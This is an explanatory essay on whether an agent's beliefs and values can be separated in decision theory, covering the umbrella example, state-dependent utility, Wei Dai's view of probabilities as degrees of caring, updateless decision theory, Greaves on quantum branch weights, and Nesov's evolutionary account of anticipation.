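# Anticipation and Preference: Whether Beliefs and Values Can Be Separated in Choosing Actions

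## What beliefs and values do in a decision

Decision theory is the study of how an agent, meaning anyone or anything that chooses between options, should act when it is unsure what those options will lead to. Decision theorists usually separate the agent's beliefs about how the world is from its values, which rank the ways the world might be. This division is close to common sense. People go to the fridge, for example, because they want milk and think there is some in it. Frank Ramsey was using the division as early as 1926 to infer people's beliefs from their behaviour, as the philosopher Johanna Thoma recounts in her handbook chapter *Decision Theory*.

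It is less clear whether anyone can say which part of an agent's conduct comes from what it expects and which part from what it wants. In 2009 and 2010, Wei Dai, Vladimir Nesov and other contributors to LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and decision-making, argued over whether probabilities might be a kind of caring. Economists had met a related problem decades earlier, when trying to infer people's beliefs from their bets. Both problems depend on a small piece of arithmetic.

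### An umbrella and a chance of rain

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* introduces the subject with a walker who must decide whether to take an umbrella. She gives each outcome a utility, a number for how good it is by her own values: 10 for a dry walk with free hands, 5 for staying dry with an umbrella to carry, 0 for getting wet. She also gives each possibility a probability, or credence, which is the weight from 0 to 1 that it carries when she works out what to do. She puts rain at 0.6. The expected utility of an act is then the sum, over the possibilities, of probability times utility:

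EU(act) = p(rain) × u(act, rain) + p(no rain) × u(act, no rain)

Taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 5 = 5, and leaving it has one of 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4. An agent who maximises expected utility therefore takes the umbrella.

"Rain" here is shorthand for all the possible worlds in which it rains, each a complete way things could be. Strictly, probabilities attach to individual worlds. Countless rainy worlds differ in details such as when the first drop falls or who wins an election abroad, and the 0.6 is their total probability.

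Suppose the walker reached that figure by starting the morning with a probability of 0.3 for rain and then seeing dark clouds, which she expects on 70% of rainy days and 20% of dry ones. The probability of rain with clouds is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21, and the probability of dry weather with clouds is 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14. Rain makes up 0.21 of the total 0.35, or 60%. Philosophers call this conditionalisation. The agent drops the possibilities that the evidence excludes and keeps the proportions among the rest. The probabilities from which an agent starts are its prior. Strictly, a prior comes before any observation, but in this example we can treat 0.3 as her prior probability of rain.

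The clouds changed what she should do. When the chance of rain was 0.3, leaving the umbrella was worth 7 and taking it was worth 5, but taking it is better once rain is more likely than not. A change in her values could have reversed the decision again. The same encyclopedia entry repeats the example with utilities of 8, 4 and 2 in place of 10, 5 and 0. The order of the outcomes and the chance of rain after she sees the clouds are unchanged, yet leaving the umbrella now wins by 4.4 to 4, because getting soaked is no longer so much worse than carrying an umbrella. So a neighbour who sees her set off without one cannot tell whether she missed the clouds or does not much mind getting wet.

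### Why a choice depends only on the product

Watching for longer would probably not resolve the neighbour's difficulty. In the formula, every probability multiplies a utility, and nothing else in the sum depends on either. If we multiply the probability of one world by any positive number k, and divide by k the utility of everything that could happen to the agent in that world, the two changes cancel. The probabilities no longer add up to 1, but we can correct that by dividing them all by their new total.

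Applying k = 1/6 to rain reduces its weight from 0.6 to 0.1 and multiplies the utilities in rain by six, so 5 becomes 30 and 0 stays 0. The weights 0.1 and 0.4 add up to 0.5, and dividing both by 0.5 gives 0.2 and 0.8.

| | Rain | No rain | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Original probabilities** | 0.6 | 0.4 | |
| Take umbrella | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Leave umbrella | 0 | 10 | 4 |
| **Rescaled probabilities** | 0.2 | 0.8 | |
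| Take umbrella | 30 | 5 | 10 |
| Leave umbrella | 0 | 10 | 8 |

Both totals have doubled because we divided the weights by 0.5, and doubling every total doesn't change their order. The same would be true if we added more options, such as a raincoat.

The first walker thinks rain is likely, and she gains as much from carrying the umbrella in rain as she loses by carrying it in dry weather. Her expected gain is 0.6 × 5 = 3 and her expected loss is 0.4 × 5 = 2. The second walker thinks rain is unlikely, but she has six times as much to lose from a soaking, so her expected gain is 0.2 × 30 = 6 and her expected loss is 0.8 × 5 = 4. The ratio is 3 to 2 for both walkers, so they will make the same choice about the umbrella every morning. They will also accept the same bets on the weather, provided that the second walker gives six times the weight to everything that happens in the rain, including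 any winnings.

Baccelli (2019), in *The Problem of State-Dependent Utility*, gives a general way to fit the same choices with different beliefs. Let p be the agent's probabilities, u her utilities, and q any other set of probabilities that gives every state some positive weight. If the utilities in each state are multiplied by p/q, then q × (p/q) × u = p × u, so the expected utilities and the choices stay the same. This applies even to the plainest sign of a fifty-fifty belief, which is not caring which side of a bet one takes, whatever the prizes. That indifference fits a probability of one third equally well if the original utilities are multiplied by 3/2 when the event happens and by 3/4 when it does not. In an example from *Belief identification with state-dependent utilities* (2022), one set of choices fits both a 90% belief in a state and a 10% belief combined with utilities that weigh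 81 times as much in that state as in the other.

The trick cannot give a positive probability to a world the agent gives probability 0, whatever the value of k, so all the rival descriptions agree on what is possible. Adding a constant to the utilities of a world does not affect choice. A walker who finds rain depressing will find it so with or without an umbrella, so the constant drops out of the comparison. Only the scale of utility within a world can play the role of probability. *The shape of incomplete preferences* says that such scale factors "would have exactly the same effects as beliefs". The cancellation also requires that the agent's acts have no bearing on which world is actual, as carrying an umbrella has no bearing on the weather. Otherwise, the total we divide by would differ between acts, which could change their ranking.

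The table shows the largest drawback of rescaling. Staying dry with an umbrella in hand is worth 5 in both columns of the original version, but after rescaling it is worth 30 in one column and 5 in the other. Economists call utility state-dependent when the utility of a prize varies with the event in which the agent receives it. Anyone who assumes that a prize is worth the same in all weather can determine the probabilities, and users of the axioms that Leonard Savage published in 1954 generally make this assumption.

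A person's bets can give a false picture of her beliefs when the value she places on money depends on the outcome. Baccelli (2015), in *Do bets reveal beliefs?*, imagines a foreigner who tries to forecast an election from the bets of a local expert. The expert believes that a certain candidate will win, but she would regard his victory as such a disaster that no sum of money would matter to her afterwards. She therefore bets against him, because winnings would still be worth having if he lost, and the foreigner concludes that he has no chance. Differences in what money can buy cause a similar problem. David Matolcsi (2026), in *Probabilities are not the right concept*, points out that a promise of ten dollars in the event of hyperinflation is worth very little, so a person who turns it down for a promise of one dollar in normal times has not shown much about how likely she thinks hyperinflation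 is.

Matolcsi looks for a prize that would be worth the same whatever happened, and proposes a new happy planet so far away that nothing on Earth affects it. If someone is indifferent between such a planet appearing if there is hyperinflation and one appearing if a random number falls below 0.10, they give hyperinflation a probability of 10%. This seems to work for rain and inflation. Matolcsi concedes that it fails for a question like how many alien civilisations exist, since one more planet may count for less in a universe already full of life.

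### What an agent values and what it will experience

Nobody who took that bet would ever see the planet. The umbrella example doesn't show that someone could care about an outcome she will never experience, because the walker would feel the rain she is trying to avoid. What she thinks likely, what she expects to feel and what she cares about all concern getting wet.

Anticipation is an agent's expectation of what it will observe or experience, whether it feels that expectation or merely computes it. Preference is an agent's ranking of ways the world could be, or of options by what they lead to. An agent can have preferences about things it never expects to observe. In a 2012 LessWrong thread, *I started my personal Life Gamification project. :D*, one commenter wanted only a description of future experiences from physics, and another replied that consequences are what matter for decisions.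 If a person makes a decision and then dies, the decision will still have consequences, though the person will have no further experiences. Similarly, the amount a person gives to a charity affects how much good the donation does, even if the donor expects to notice no difference.

Suppose a donor can fund one of two clinics abroad, neither of which reports back. The first will treat one patient with probability 0.9, and the second will treat three with probability 0.5. If the donor values each treatment equally, the expected utilities are 0.9 and 1.5, so the donor should fund the second clinic. Either way, the donor expects to see only a line on a bank statement. The probabilities therefore affect the choice even though they concern outcomes the donor will never see.

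Some donors surely give for the warm feeling it brings, but a cheque to either clinic would bring that feeling equally, so it cannot explain why anyone would compare the clinics. The theory also doesn't require donors to have this motive, because a utility can measure the strength of any desire. As Thoma notes in her handbook chapter, I may strongly desire somebody else's happiness even if it does not make me happy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the starker example of a parent who would rather die than let a child die.

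If people make decisions by weighing consequences, it is not obvious what expecting an experience adds. Matolcsi treats anticipation as another decision, in which a person gambles some time on thinking through what would follow from an event. That time is well used if the event happens and wasted if it does not. This account fits much of ordinary planning. It also implies that anticipation depends on stakes as well as odds, since it can make sense to rehearse for an unlikely fire before a likely traffic jam. It fits less well with dread before an operation, which patients feel whether or not it is useful to them.

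### Mental states or summaries of choice

Whether the two walkers in the table differ depends on what one takes a probability to describe. *Folk Psychology and the Interpretation of Decision Theory* (Thoma, 2021) sets out two readings. On the mentalist reading, probabilities and utilities are states of mind, roughly degrees of belief and strengths of desire, that cause and explain what people do. On the behavioural reading, which is common in economics, a preference redescribes what an agent chooses or would choose, and probabilities and utilities redescribe those preferences.

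A mentalist will say that one walker expects rain and the other dreads it, and that their choices happen not to show which is which. We might still find out by asking them, or by seeing who looks surprised when the rain starts. For a strict behaviourist, the table describes one agent in two ways, and choosing between the descriptions is a matter of convention, like choosing between inches and centimetres.

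Most philosophers side with the mentalists, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015, revised August 2025). The usual reason is that preferences should be able to explain choices. If preferring coffee to tea just means choosing coffee over tea, the preference cannot explain the choice.

Thoma defends the minority view with an example. Her flatmate sees her drink coffee one morning and tea the next. His everyday explanation is that she prefers the taste of coffee but wanted steady nerves for an important meeting on the second day. A decision-theoretic model cannot use "coffee" and "tea" as its outcomes, because her choices between them would look inconsistent. It needs more detailed outcomes, such as tea of a certain quality, on the day of a meeting, with enough milk left and no need to hurry. Thoma doubts that people have an attitude towards each of these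 detailed outcomes, even when they choose sensibly and for a reason. The everyday explanation relies on broad likes and worries, which a modeller can infer from a pattern of choices without claiming that the model's numbers exist in anyone's mind. The behavioural reading also covers rats and pigeons, whose choices researchers have modelled in the same way.

Thoma extends the argument to probability and utility, since these must cover the same finely divided outcomes or the states that bring them about. Here the argument seems to me to prove less than a behaviourist would need, because Thoma allows that graded beliefs about broader matters are plausible enough, and the belief that it will probably rain is a very broad one.

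The behavioural reading has another problem. If probabilities and utilities exist only as a way of representing consistent preferences, then an agent whose choices break the axioms has neither, as Thoma explains in the handbook chapter. This is hard to accept when a walker dithers over umbrellas but still plainly thinks it will rain. Mentalists avoid this result, but they must explain what makes 0.6 the right figure for her and 0.2 the wrong one, when every choice she could make fits both.

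### Five views

Philosophers, economists and LessWrong contributors have given five main accounts of how belief and value share the work:

- Probabilities measure how much an agent cares about each possible world, an interpretation towards which Wei Dai (2009), in *What Are Probabilities, Anyway?*, leaned.
- Anticipation follows what an agent can control, while preference says what it values, as Nesov proposed.
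- Beliefs and values are separate, and choices can reveal each of them, given certain assumptions about how the value of a prize behaves.
- Choices reveal only a mixture of probability and utility, and any division of that mixture rests on convention or on evidence of another kind.
- A desire is itself a kind of belief, namely a belief about what would be good.

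## The view that probabilities measure how much an agent cares about each possible world

The walker with the umbrella could defend her 0.6 by pointing at the clouds, and her initial 0.3 by citing past weather. If someone kept asking for the evidence behind each figure, she would eventually reach weights she held before she had any evidence. In *What Are Probabilities, Anyway?*, Dai attached such weights to whole histories of possible worlds and considered four things they might stand for.

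### Four readings of a prior

On the mainstream reading, only one possible world is real, and the weights are beliefs about which one it is. Dai saw several difficulties with this. It seems arbitrary for one world to be real and the others not. Most possible worlds contain no life, so we would have to be very lucky for the real one to contain any. Before observing anything, nobody knows how the real world came to be real, so nobody has grounds for choosing one set of weights over another.

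Another view is that all possible worlds are real, and the weights are beliefs about which one the agent is in. An agent that has observed nothing has no reason to favour any world, which suggests giving them all equal weight. This is impossible if there is one world for every whole number, because equal weights would add up to either zero or infinity instead of one. Some commenters proposed spreading the weight evenly over a continuous range instead, but then the result depends on which quantity we spread it over. If the side of a square is equally likely to have any length between 0 and 1, the chance that its area is below 1/4 is 1/2. If the area is equally likely to have any value between 0 and 1, that chance is 1/4.

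The weights might also measure how real each world is, a quantity LessWrong contributors sometimes call "reality fluid". Dai suggested picturing an infinite collection of computers, each running a random program. Worlds that a short program can produce would run on more of the computers, and in that sense there would be more of them. But it seems just as arbitrary for some worlds to be more real than others as for only one to be real, and an agent without observations knows nothing about how real each world is.

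Dai leaned towards the remaining reading, that all possible worlds are real and the weights measure how much the agent cares about each. The formula for expected utility allows this because it uses probabilities only to multiply utilities. The weights are still arbitrary, but people are allowed to have arbitrary values, unlike arbitrary beliefs. Dai also described the move less favourably, as adding one more hard problem to those classed as "values", where it may never be solved.

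Dai regarded arbitrariness as the main problem with all four readings. A prior should represent total ignorance, yet anyone who looks at a particular prior can infer something from it. The universal distribution, for example, treats the history of the world as the output of a computer fed with random bits, so a history that needs a program of n bits gets a weight of about 1/2ⁿ. But the length of the program depends on which computer someone chooses. In *Probabilities are not the right concept*, Matolcsi points out that on some convoluted machine, the laws of physics plus Bigfoot standing in the next room have a very short program. Defenders of the distribution reply that changing the machine changes any probability by at most a constant factor, which enough evidence will overcome. Matolcsi answers that he has to decide whether to go next door using the limited evidence he has.

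Dai also considered whether evolution could have given us a good prior through our genes. We can trust such a prior only if evolution works roughly like learning from evidence, and then we can ask what prior evolution started from.

This reasoning shows that we can comfortably accept something arbitrary in our values, but I don't think it shows that priors are values. Matolcsi is unwilling to treat a friend's 50% credence that Bigfoot exists as a taste, like a taste for vanilla, and most people would probably agree with him. People also seem to agree about chances much more than about what is worth having, which is odd if both are forms of caring. Dai offered a tentative explanation in a comment under *Why the beliefs/values dichotomy?* (2009). People who share a prior can tell each other their conclusions, whereas people with different priors would have to pass on all their evidence. Evolution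 may therefore have favoured common priors, so that we differ mostly in our utilities.

### Updateless decision theory

Dai also favoured treating probabilities as degrees of care because this suited a theory of choice that Dai had proposed earlier the same year in *Towards a New Decision Theory*. LessWrong contributors came to call the theory updateless decision theory, or UDT. An agent following UDT picks the best policy by its prior and does not discard the worlds that its observations seem to rule out.

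In Dai's version, the agent is a computer program, S. Its input, X, contains all its memories and sensory data, and its output, Y, is its decision. The universe is also a program, and it runs S. S decides by working out how the universe would unfold if S returned one output or another on input X. The output matters wherever the universe runs S or a different program that must logically give the same outputs.

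S may not know which program describes its universe, so its designers give it a list, P1, P2, P3 and so on. They also give it a utility function, U, over vectors of the form ⟨E1, E2, E3, …⟩, where E1 is a complete history of what happens when P1 runs, E2 is a history of P2, and so on. S then chooses the output Y that makes this sum as large as possible:

Σ P_Y(⟨E1, E2, E3, …⟩) × U(⟨E1, E2, E3, …⟩)

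P_Y is the probability that the histories would turn out in a given way if S returned Y. U already includes the importance of each world, so the formula contains no probability that P1 rather than P2 is the real world. If the agent's preferences about each world do not depend on what happens in the others, we can write U as a weighted sum, w1 × u1(E1) + w2 × u2(E2) + …, and the weights serve as a prior.

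So care replaces the prior here, but not every probability. P_Y comes from what Dai called a "mathematical intuition subroutine", which estimates the results of calculations that S cannot finish. An agent may be unsure whether a very large number is prime, but the answer is the same in every possible world, so caring about some worlds more than others cannot represent this uncertainty. Dai regarded using expected utility for this sort of uncertainty as a temporary placeholder.

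S never conditionalises. When it receives X, it can ignore any program on its list that never runs it with that input and does not depend on its answer in any other way, because that program will run the same way whatever S does. Ignoring these programs usually leads to the same choice as setting their weights to zero, but not in a problem called counterfactual mugging.

In Dai's version of the problem, an agent with $100 faces a fair coin toss. If the coin lands heads, the agent can hand over its $100. If it lands tails, a reliable predictor pays the agent $10,000, but only if the predictor expects the agent would have handed over the money on heads.

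| Policy on seeing heads | Balance if heads | Balance if tails | Total with weights of ½ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand over $100 | $0 | $10,100 | $5,050 |
| Keep it | $100 | $100 | $100 |

Suppose the coin has landed heads and the agent has seen it. An agent that conditionalises drops the tails world and keeps its $100, while a UDT agent hands the money over. The UDT agent's weight of ½ on tails can hardly be a belief that the coin landed tails, because the agent is looking at heads. It makes more sense to say that the agent still cares about the tails world and pays because doing so brings a benefit there. But the weight could also be described as a record of how likely tails was when the designers built the agent, so UDT fits the caring view well without requiring it.

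The 2009 version of UDT chose an output for each input separately, which can cause trouble. Imagine a world that runs S twice, showing it a red card in one room and a blue card in another, and rewards it only if the two answers differ. The best answer to red depends on the answer to blue, and the reverse is also true. Dai revised the theory in February 2010 so that the agent chooses a whole policy at once. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, gives the revised rule formally. For every mapping f from inputs to outputs, the agent computes

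EU(f) = Σ M(f, E) × U(E)

where M(f, E) is the probability of the histories E if the agent follows f. It finds the best mapping before it considers any input, and afterwards it only has to look up what that mapping prescribes for the input it receives.

### When care behaves like probability

The weighted sum was only a special case of Dai's utility function. A LessWrong commenter illustrated the difference with an agent that receives chocolate in two worlds, P1 and P2. One plan yields five pieces in P1 and one in P2, and another yields three in P1 and two in P2. An agent that values the total prefers the first plan, by 6 pieces to 5. Its choices match those of an agent that thinks P1 and P2 are equally likely and wants as much chocolate as possible, since the expected amounts are then 3 and 2.5.

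An agent that values the product of the two amounts prefers the second plan, by 6 to 5. An extra piece in P1 is worth more to this agent when P2 has more chocolate and worth nothing when P2 has none, which no fixed weight on P1 can express.

The 50/50 description still works if the amounts are positive and the agent knows exactly what each plan yields, because ranking plans by the product is then the same as ranking them by the sum of the logarithms. An agent that thinks the worlds equally likely and gets less out of each additional piece could rank plans this way. The description fails when the agent is unsure what its choice will bring about. Suppose it can have two pieces in each world for certain, or an even chance of one piece in each world or three in each. The average product is 4 for the safe plan and (1 + 9)/2 = 5 for the risky one. An agent that values the product therefore takes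 the risky plan, even though the safe plan has the higher average sum of logarithms.

The general condition is an axiom called Independence, which Dai discussed in *Why the beliefs/values dichotomy?* Informally, it requires that what an agent prefers to happen in one possible world not depend on what happens in the others. In Dai's example, one transparent box holds an apple and another holds an orange. There are also two kinds of opaque box, whose contents depend on a coin toss. One kind holds an apple if the coin lands heads and an orange if it lands tails, and the other kind holds the reverse. Someone could consistently prefer one kind of opaque box, perhaps because apples go better with heads. But someone who prefers both kinds to both transparent boxes violates Independence, since she wants an apple in the heads world only if she gets an orange in the tails world.

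Dai thought that human preferences satisfy Independence at least approximately, but was unsure why. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of LessWrong, had argued that anyone who violates it can be drained of money through a series of trades. Dai replied that this argument seems to require circular preferences, and that an agent can violate Independence without having them.

The caring view arguably makes this puzzle harder. If only one world is real, the woman choosing a box will get one piece of fruit, so she has an obvious reason to judge each possible outcome by itself. If both worlds are real, both pieces of fruit exist, and wanting one of each is no stranger than wanting one's children to have different careers. An agent that cares about many real worlds therefore needs another reason to value them separately. Without one, there may be no measure of caring that can serve as a prior.

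### Caring about quantum branches

Some physicists and philosophers believe in many real worlds because of quantum mechanics. On the Everett, or many-worlds, interpretation, every possible result of a quantum measurement occurs, each in its own branch of the universe. The theory gives each branch a number called an amplitude, and the square of the amplitude's size is the branch's weight. Under the Born rule of ordinary quantum mechanics, this weight is the probability of the result, and experiments agree with the rule extremely well. But if every result occurs, it is unclear what the weight is a probability of.

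Greaves (2003), in *Understanding Deutsch's Probability in a Deterministic Multiverse*, argues that a branch's probability should be understood as the degree to which a rational agent cares about that branch. Suppose Alice is about to measure the spin of a particle. Afterwards one Alice will see "up" and another will see "down", and both will be related to the present Alice as people normally are to their later selves. Other philosophers had argued that she should feel unsure which of them she will become. Greaves disagrees, because Alice already knows that she will see up and that she will see down, although no single future Alice will see both, and there is no further fact for her to be unsure about.

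Alice still has to weigh her successors' interests against each other. In Greaves's example, an agent who hates olives must decide whether to sign a form. If she signs, her spin-up successor will have to eat olives and her spin-down successor will get chocolate. If she doesn't, neither will get food. Suppose chocolate has a value of 1, olives −1 and no food 0. If the spin-down branch has a weight of 0.7, signing is worth 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4, so she should sign. On Greaves's account, she signs because she cares more about the successor who gets chocolate.

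Greaves built on an argument by the physicist David Deutsch, which the philosopher David Wallace had developed. Deutsch and Wallace wanted to prove that any rational agent who believes in branching must use the branch weights as if they were probabilities. This requirement is much stronger than anything in ordinary decision theory, where two rational people can disagree about the chance of rain. Besides the usual axioms, the proof needs measurement neutrality, the assumption that a rational agent cares only about which quantity is measured, on which quantum state and for what payoffs, and not about how the apparatus measures it.

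The proof begins with two branches of equal weight, which the agent must count equally because of symmetry. The same holds for any number of equal branches. Suppose a measurement has two results, A and B, with weights of 2/3 and 1/3. An experimenter can perform it with an additional system so that it produces three branches of weight 1/3 each, two with result A and one with result B. The agent must count these three equally, so A gets two thirds of the total. By measurement neutrality, A must also count for two thirds if the experimenter measures directly and each result has only one branch.

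Someone who thinks that all her successors deserve equal care will object to this last step. She agrees that A counts for two thirds when it has two of three branches, but she wants it to count for a half when it has one of two. Greaves does not think measurement neutrality can be used against this objector, since it assumes what she denies. The difficulty with the objector's position is that branches can't be counted, because branching is gradual and approximate, and the number of branches depends on how finely we choose to describe it.

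The same difficulty affects other rules that might replace the Born rule. Suppose an agent cares about branches in proportion to the square of their weight. Two branches of weight 1/2 then each get half of her care. If we redescribe one of them as two branches of weight 1/4, the squares are 1/4, 1/16 and 1/16, and the undivided branch now gets two thirds of her care, although only the description has changed. Caring in proportion to weight avoids this problem, because the weights of the parts always add up to the weight of the whole.

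Even so, an agent does not seem obliged to care about branches in proportion to their weight. The blog post *Values and consequences in economics and quantum mechanics* argues that someone might just as well prefer to receive money on branches with low weight, or might care about branches on which she does not exist. One reader added an example from the philosopher Adam Elga, in which a person prefers being an astronaut to being a philosopher, yet wants to be an astronaut on one branch and a philosopher on another. This repeats the fruit problem and would undermine the proof in the same way. The reader thought that Wallace would dismiss the wish as incoherent because no one could carry out a physical process that satisfies it, but suspected that this reply was controversial.

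Greaves largely accepts that the proof does not compel anyone, and treats caring about branches according to their weight as close to a basic principle of rationality. Greaves compares this to self-interest. If a person is only a series of stages linked by memory and causation, perhaps the only reason the present stage should care about the later ones is that self-interest consists in doing so. Greaves claims that an agent who ignores branch weights is consistent but irrational, as is a person who ignores her own future.

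This gives Dai's view less support than it might appear to. Alice's successors are her own future selves, so she has a familiar reason to care about them, and physics provides the weights. Dai's worlds need not be connected to each other, and nothing outside the agent provides weights for them. When one commenter on Dai's post appealed to the Born rule as a weighting that doesn't depend on what anyone wants, another replied that there are infinitely many possible worlds in which quantum mechanics is false. Greaves's agent also has ordinary beliefs about whether quantum mechanics is true, so care replaces probability only within the theory.

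### A prior that favours pleasant worlds

If people may care about possible worlds however they like, they may be tempted to care mostly about the nice ones. A commenter on *What Are Probabilities, Anyway?* asked whether, on this view, a creationist and a rational atheist differ only in taste. Scientists use a prior that favours simple worlds, many of which end badly for the commenter. The commenter asked why not adopt a "wishful thinking" prior instead, under which everything works out.

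Dai replied that choosing the initial weights would be a task for moral philosophy, as choosing a utility function already is. People don't set every utility to infinity to feel satisfied, because those utilities wouldn't reflect their actual values. Similarly, they can't just adopt an optimistic prior, because they care about worlds where things may go badly and want to improve them.

In this view, the weight on a world represents how much it matters what happens there, whether good or bad. Another commenter called the view bizarre because caring about living until tomorrow doesn't normally mean giving death a probability of zero, which would make a person happy to step in front of a bus. This objection confuses caring about a world with liking it. Someone who is careful near buses gives plenty of weight to worlds in which a bus might hit her.

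The commenter also asked why anyone should worry about the difficult worlds when there are presumably infinitely many in which everything goes well by default. The umbrella example suggests an answer. Suppose the walker puts 0.9 of her weight on a world where she will have a lovely day, worth 10, whatever she does. She divides the remaining 0.1 between rain and dry weather in the same proportions as before, 0.06 and 0.04. Taking the umbrella is now worth 9 + 0.3 + 0.2 = 9.5, and leaving it is worth 9 + 0 + 0.4 = 9.4, so she still takes it. The lovely day adds the same amount to both options, so her decision depends only on the worlds where her choice makes a difference, however little weight they have.

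Wishful weights therefore affect what an agent does only if they favour worlds that reward some particular act, such as buying lottery tickets. The commenter's example was a world that satisfies people's preferences according to how much of their skin they cover in red paint. Dai asked whether, given a conclusive argument that all possible worlds are real, the commenter would put all their money into lottery tickets. If not, the commenter already cares more about simple worlds. The commenter called this a good point, but added that wishing had never put money in their bank account, and took that as evidence about which world they were in.

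Dai's question shows that hardly anyone has a wishful prior, but not that having one would be a mistake. If someone cared only about the worlds in which her ticket wins, on this view she would be right to buy it, even though she would lose her money in nearly every world the rest of us care about. An ordinary Bayesian cannot accuse her of inconsistency either, since her prior may obey all the laws of probability, but can say that she is wrong about what will happen. On the caring view, we can say only that she doesn't care about what we care about, and I find this the hardest part of the view to accept.

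### What past frequencies are worth

Another commenter had noticed that coins land heads about half the time and asked whether accepting the caring view required giving up the idea that such regularities mean anything.

An agent can act as if it updated its probabilities on evidence even if how much it cares about each possible world never changes. *Towards a New Decision Theory* describes an urn that holds five red balls and five white ones. An agent must state the probability of red before each draw, and it scores better the more probability it gave to the colour that appears. The agent cares equally about its score in each of the 10! (about 3.6 million) orders in which the balls can come out. Its best policy is to state the proportion of red balls left in the urn, which is 5/10 at first, 4/9 after one red ball and 3/8 after two. Conditionalising would give the same answers. The agent arrives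 at them because the answer it gives after seeing two red balls, for example, affects its score only in the orders that begin with two red balls.

The same goes for a coin of unknown bias. Suppose an agent divides its care equally between worlds where the coin is fair and worlds where it lands heads 90% of the time. It then sees five heads and five tails. Whatever the order of the tosses, the worlds that match it receive 0.5¹⁰ of the agent's care for fair-coin worlds and 0.9⁵ × 0.1⁵ of its care for biased-coin worlds, which is about 165 times less. The agent will therefore bet on the next toss almost exactly as if it knew the coin was fair.

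This depends on what the agent cared about to begin with. An agent that cared most about worlds where long-standing patterns suddenly reverse would draw the opposite conclusion from the same record. This is the problem of induction, which also arises for people who think of their priors as beliefs.

The commenter also asks why we have seen such an orderly sequence of heads and tails if every sequence occurs in some world. This question is especially difficult for Greaves, because the evidence for quantum mechanics consists of observed frequencies, and on the Everett interpretation every possible run of results occurs on some branch. If a theory predicts that every result occurs, observing any particular result would seem not to support it.

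Greaves answers with a betting argument. Before a measurement, Alice should accept bets on its result at odds that match how much she cares about each branch. If she then revises her confidence in the theory by any rule other than conditionalisation, a bookmaker can offer her a set of bets that she will accept and that will lose her money on every branch. So she should learn from results just as she would if they were matters of chance. Greaves presents this as a plausible conjecture, but admits that the bookmaker cannot exploit an agent who insists that the results are irrelevant to the theory and doesn't change her confidence at all.

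In the LessWrong thread *Problems of the Deutsch-Wallace version of Many Worlds*, one commenter thought it reasonable to use an argument about decisions to work out how confident to be that a detector will flash in a certain place. Mitchell Porter replied by asking about experiments in which light forms bright and dark bands. He asked how a rule about maximising utility could require anyone to expect fewer photons in the dark bands unless fewer photons really arrive there.

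I think Porter's question is a good one. Greaves can at least say that there is less of the branches in which the photons go astray, because branch weight is a physical quantity. Dai's fourth reading has no similar quantity. It can explain why an agent who cares about orderly worlds should act as if order will continue, but it doesn't let us say that an orderly record was likely.

### The altruist and the coin

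One commenter asked Dai's readers how to express a probability of 0.5 for heads in terms of caring. Someone answered that you care equally about your selves who see heads and your selves who see tails. If you didn't care what happened to you after seeing heads, you would give tails a probability of one. You would be wrong in about half the worlds, but you wouldn't care about those worlds.

The questioner then imagined an altruist who sees that the coin has landed tails but still cares about the people in the worlds where it landed heads. She would surely say that the probability of tails in her own world was close to one. But her care is as evenly divided as it was before the toss, so the questioner asked what that probability measures.

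The problem is clearer in a bet offered to the altruist after she has seen tails. She wins £1 for charity if the coin landed tails and pays £1,000 if it landed heads. She should accept, because accepting loses no money in the heads worlds. The people who resemble her there have seen heads, and what she does on seeing tails has no effect on them. Multiplying the payoffs by her care for each world gives ½ × £1 − ½ × £1,000, which makes the bet look terrible because it wrongly counts a £1,000 loss in the heads worlds.

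One suggestion in the discussion was that a probability reflects how much an agent thinks it can influence a world, as well as how much it cares about that world. Dai referred readers to *Towards a New Decision Theory* for the details. A UDT agent that has seen tails ignores the heads worlds when its answer doesn't affect them, but considers them again when a predictor makes them depend on its answer, as in counterfactual mugging. It cares about those worlds the same amount in both cases. The altruist's near-certainty about tails could then measure where her choices have effects, in which case what she expects to see would be different from what she values.

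## The view that anticipation follows what an agent can control

The suggestion that the altruist's certainty tracks where her choices have effects resembles a view Nesov defended in LessWrong comments in 2010, after at first treating anticipation and caring as the same thing.

### Why creatures expect an orderly world

Vladimir Slepnev, who posts on LessWrong as cousin_it, once pressed Dai about teacups. If all possible worlds are real, some of them contain a teacup just like yours that is about to turn into a pheasant. Dai was still willing to bet a large sum that the teacup would stay a teacup. Slepnev asked why people should happen to have a "preference" for such an orderly world. Dai thought the question was open, but Nesov answered it with evolution. Put in order, Nesov's comments from that year give this argument:

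1. Creatures that act well survive and reproduce more than others, and expecting the right things helps a creature to act well.
2. Evolution works through causes within one world. What an ancestor did could help its descendants only by having effects in the world where they would live.
3. Creatures therefore come to expect the kind of world in which their ancestors' actions had effects. For us, this is an orderly world where teacups stay teacups.
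4. What a creature values need not stop at the edge of that world, since it can think about, and care about, things that never affected its ancestors.
5. So what a creature anticipates does not settle what it values.

In a world where cheese stays cheese, a mouse that spent half its day preparing for cheese to turn into owls would leave fewer young than its neighbours. Mice in that world will therefore end up expecting cheese to stay cheese, whatever happens in other worlds.

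The fourth step needs more support, because evolution might also have confined our values to the world in which it shaped them. Nesov replied that our values only had to fit that world roughly. A mind that can think about all sorts of concepts can value all sorts of concepts, and any set of values that led our ancestors to behave sensibly would have been enough. This is plausible, since people care about many things that did nothing for their ancestors, such as the fate of species they will never meet. But it shows only that values could extend beyond the world we expect, not that anyone's actually do.

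### How Nesov separated anticipation from caring

In July 2010, Nesov had suggested a much more radical first version of this view, in which people expect certain things to happen because those things belong to the part of the "game" that they value playing and are able to play. The laws of physics are then a projection of our preferences, and we came to value lawful worlds because we evolved to act within them. On this view, an agent cannot learn from observations which world is real. It follows a plan that prescribes a response to each observation, and the most it can learn from an observation is what its own prior already was.

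One reader asked whether Nesov had given an evolutionary explanation of probability. Nesov replied that it was much worse, because the same reasoning seemed to explain particle physics, and added that this couldn't be right.

The first version also seemed to imply that if someone will never find herself in a situation because she doesn't care about it, she could get there by starting to care. Nesov denied this, arguing that changing what you anticipate doesn't change what happens, and that if you changed what you cared about, the new preference would no longer be yours. Another commenter agreed that no one could gain such a power by caring differently, and argued that someone whose brain was altered to care mostly about winning lotteries should still expect to lose. But that commenter drew the opposite conclusion, that the weights on future experiences are part of the mathematics of the universe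 and don't depend on anyone's preferences.

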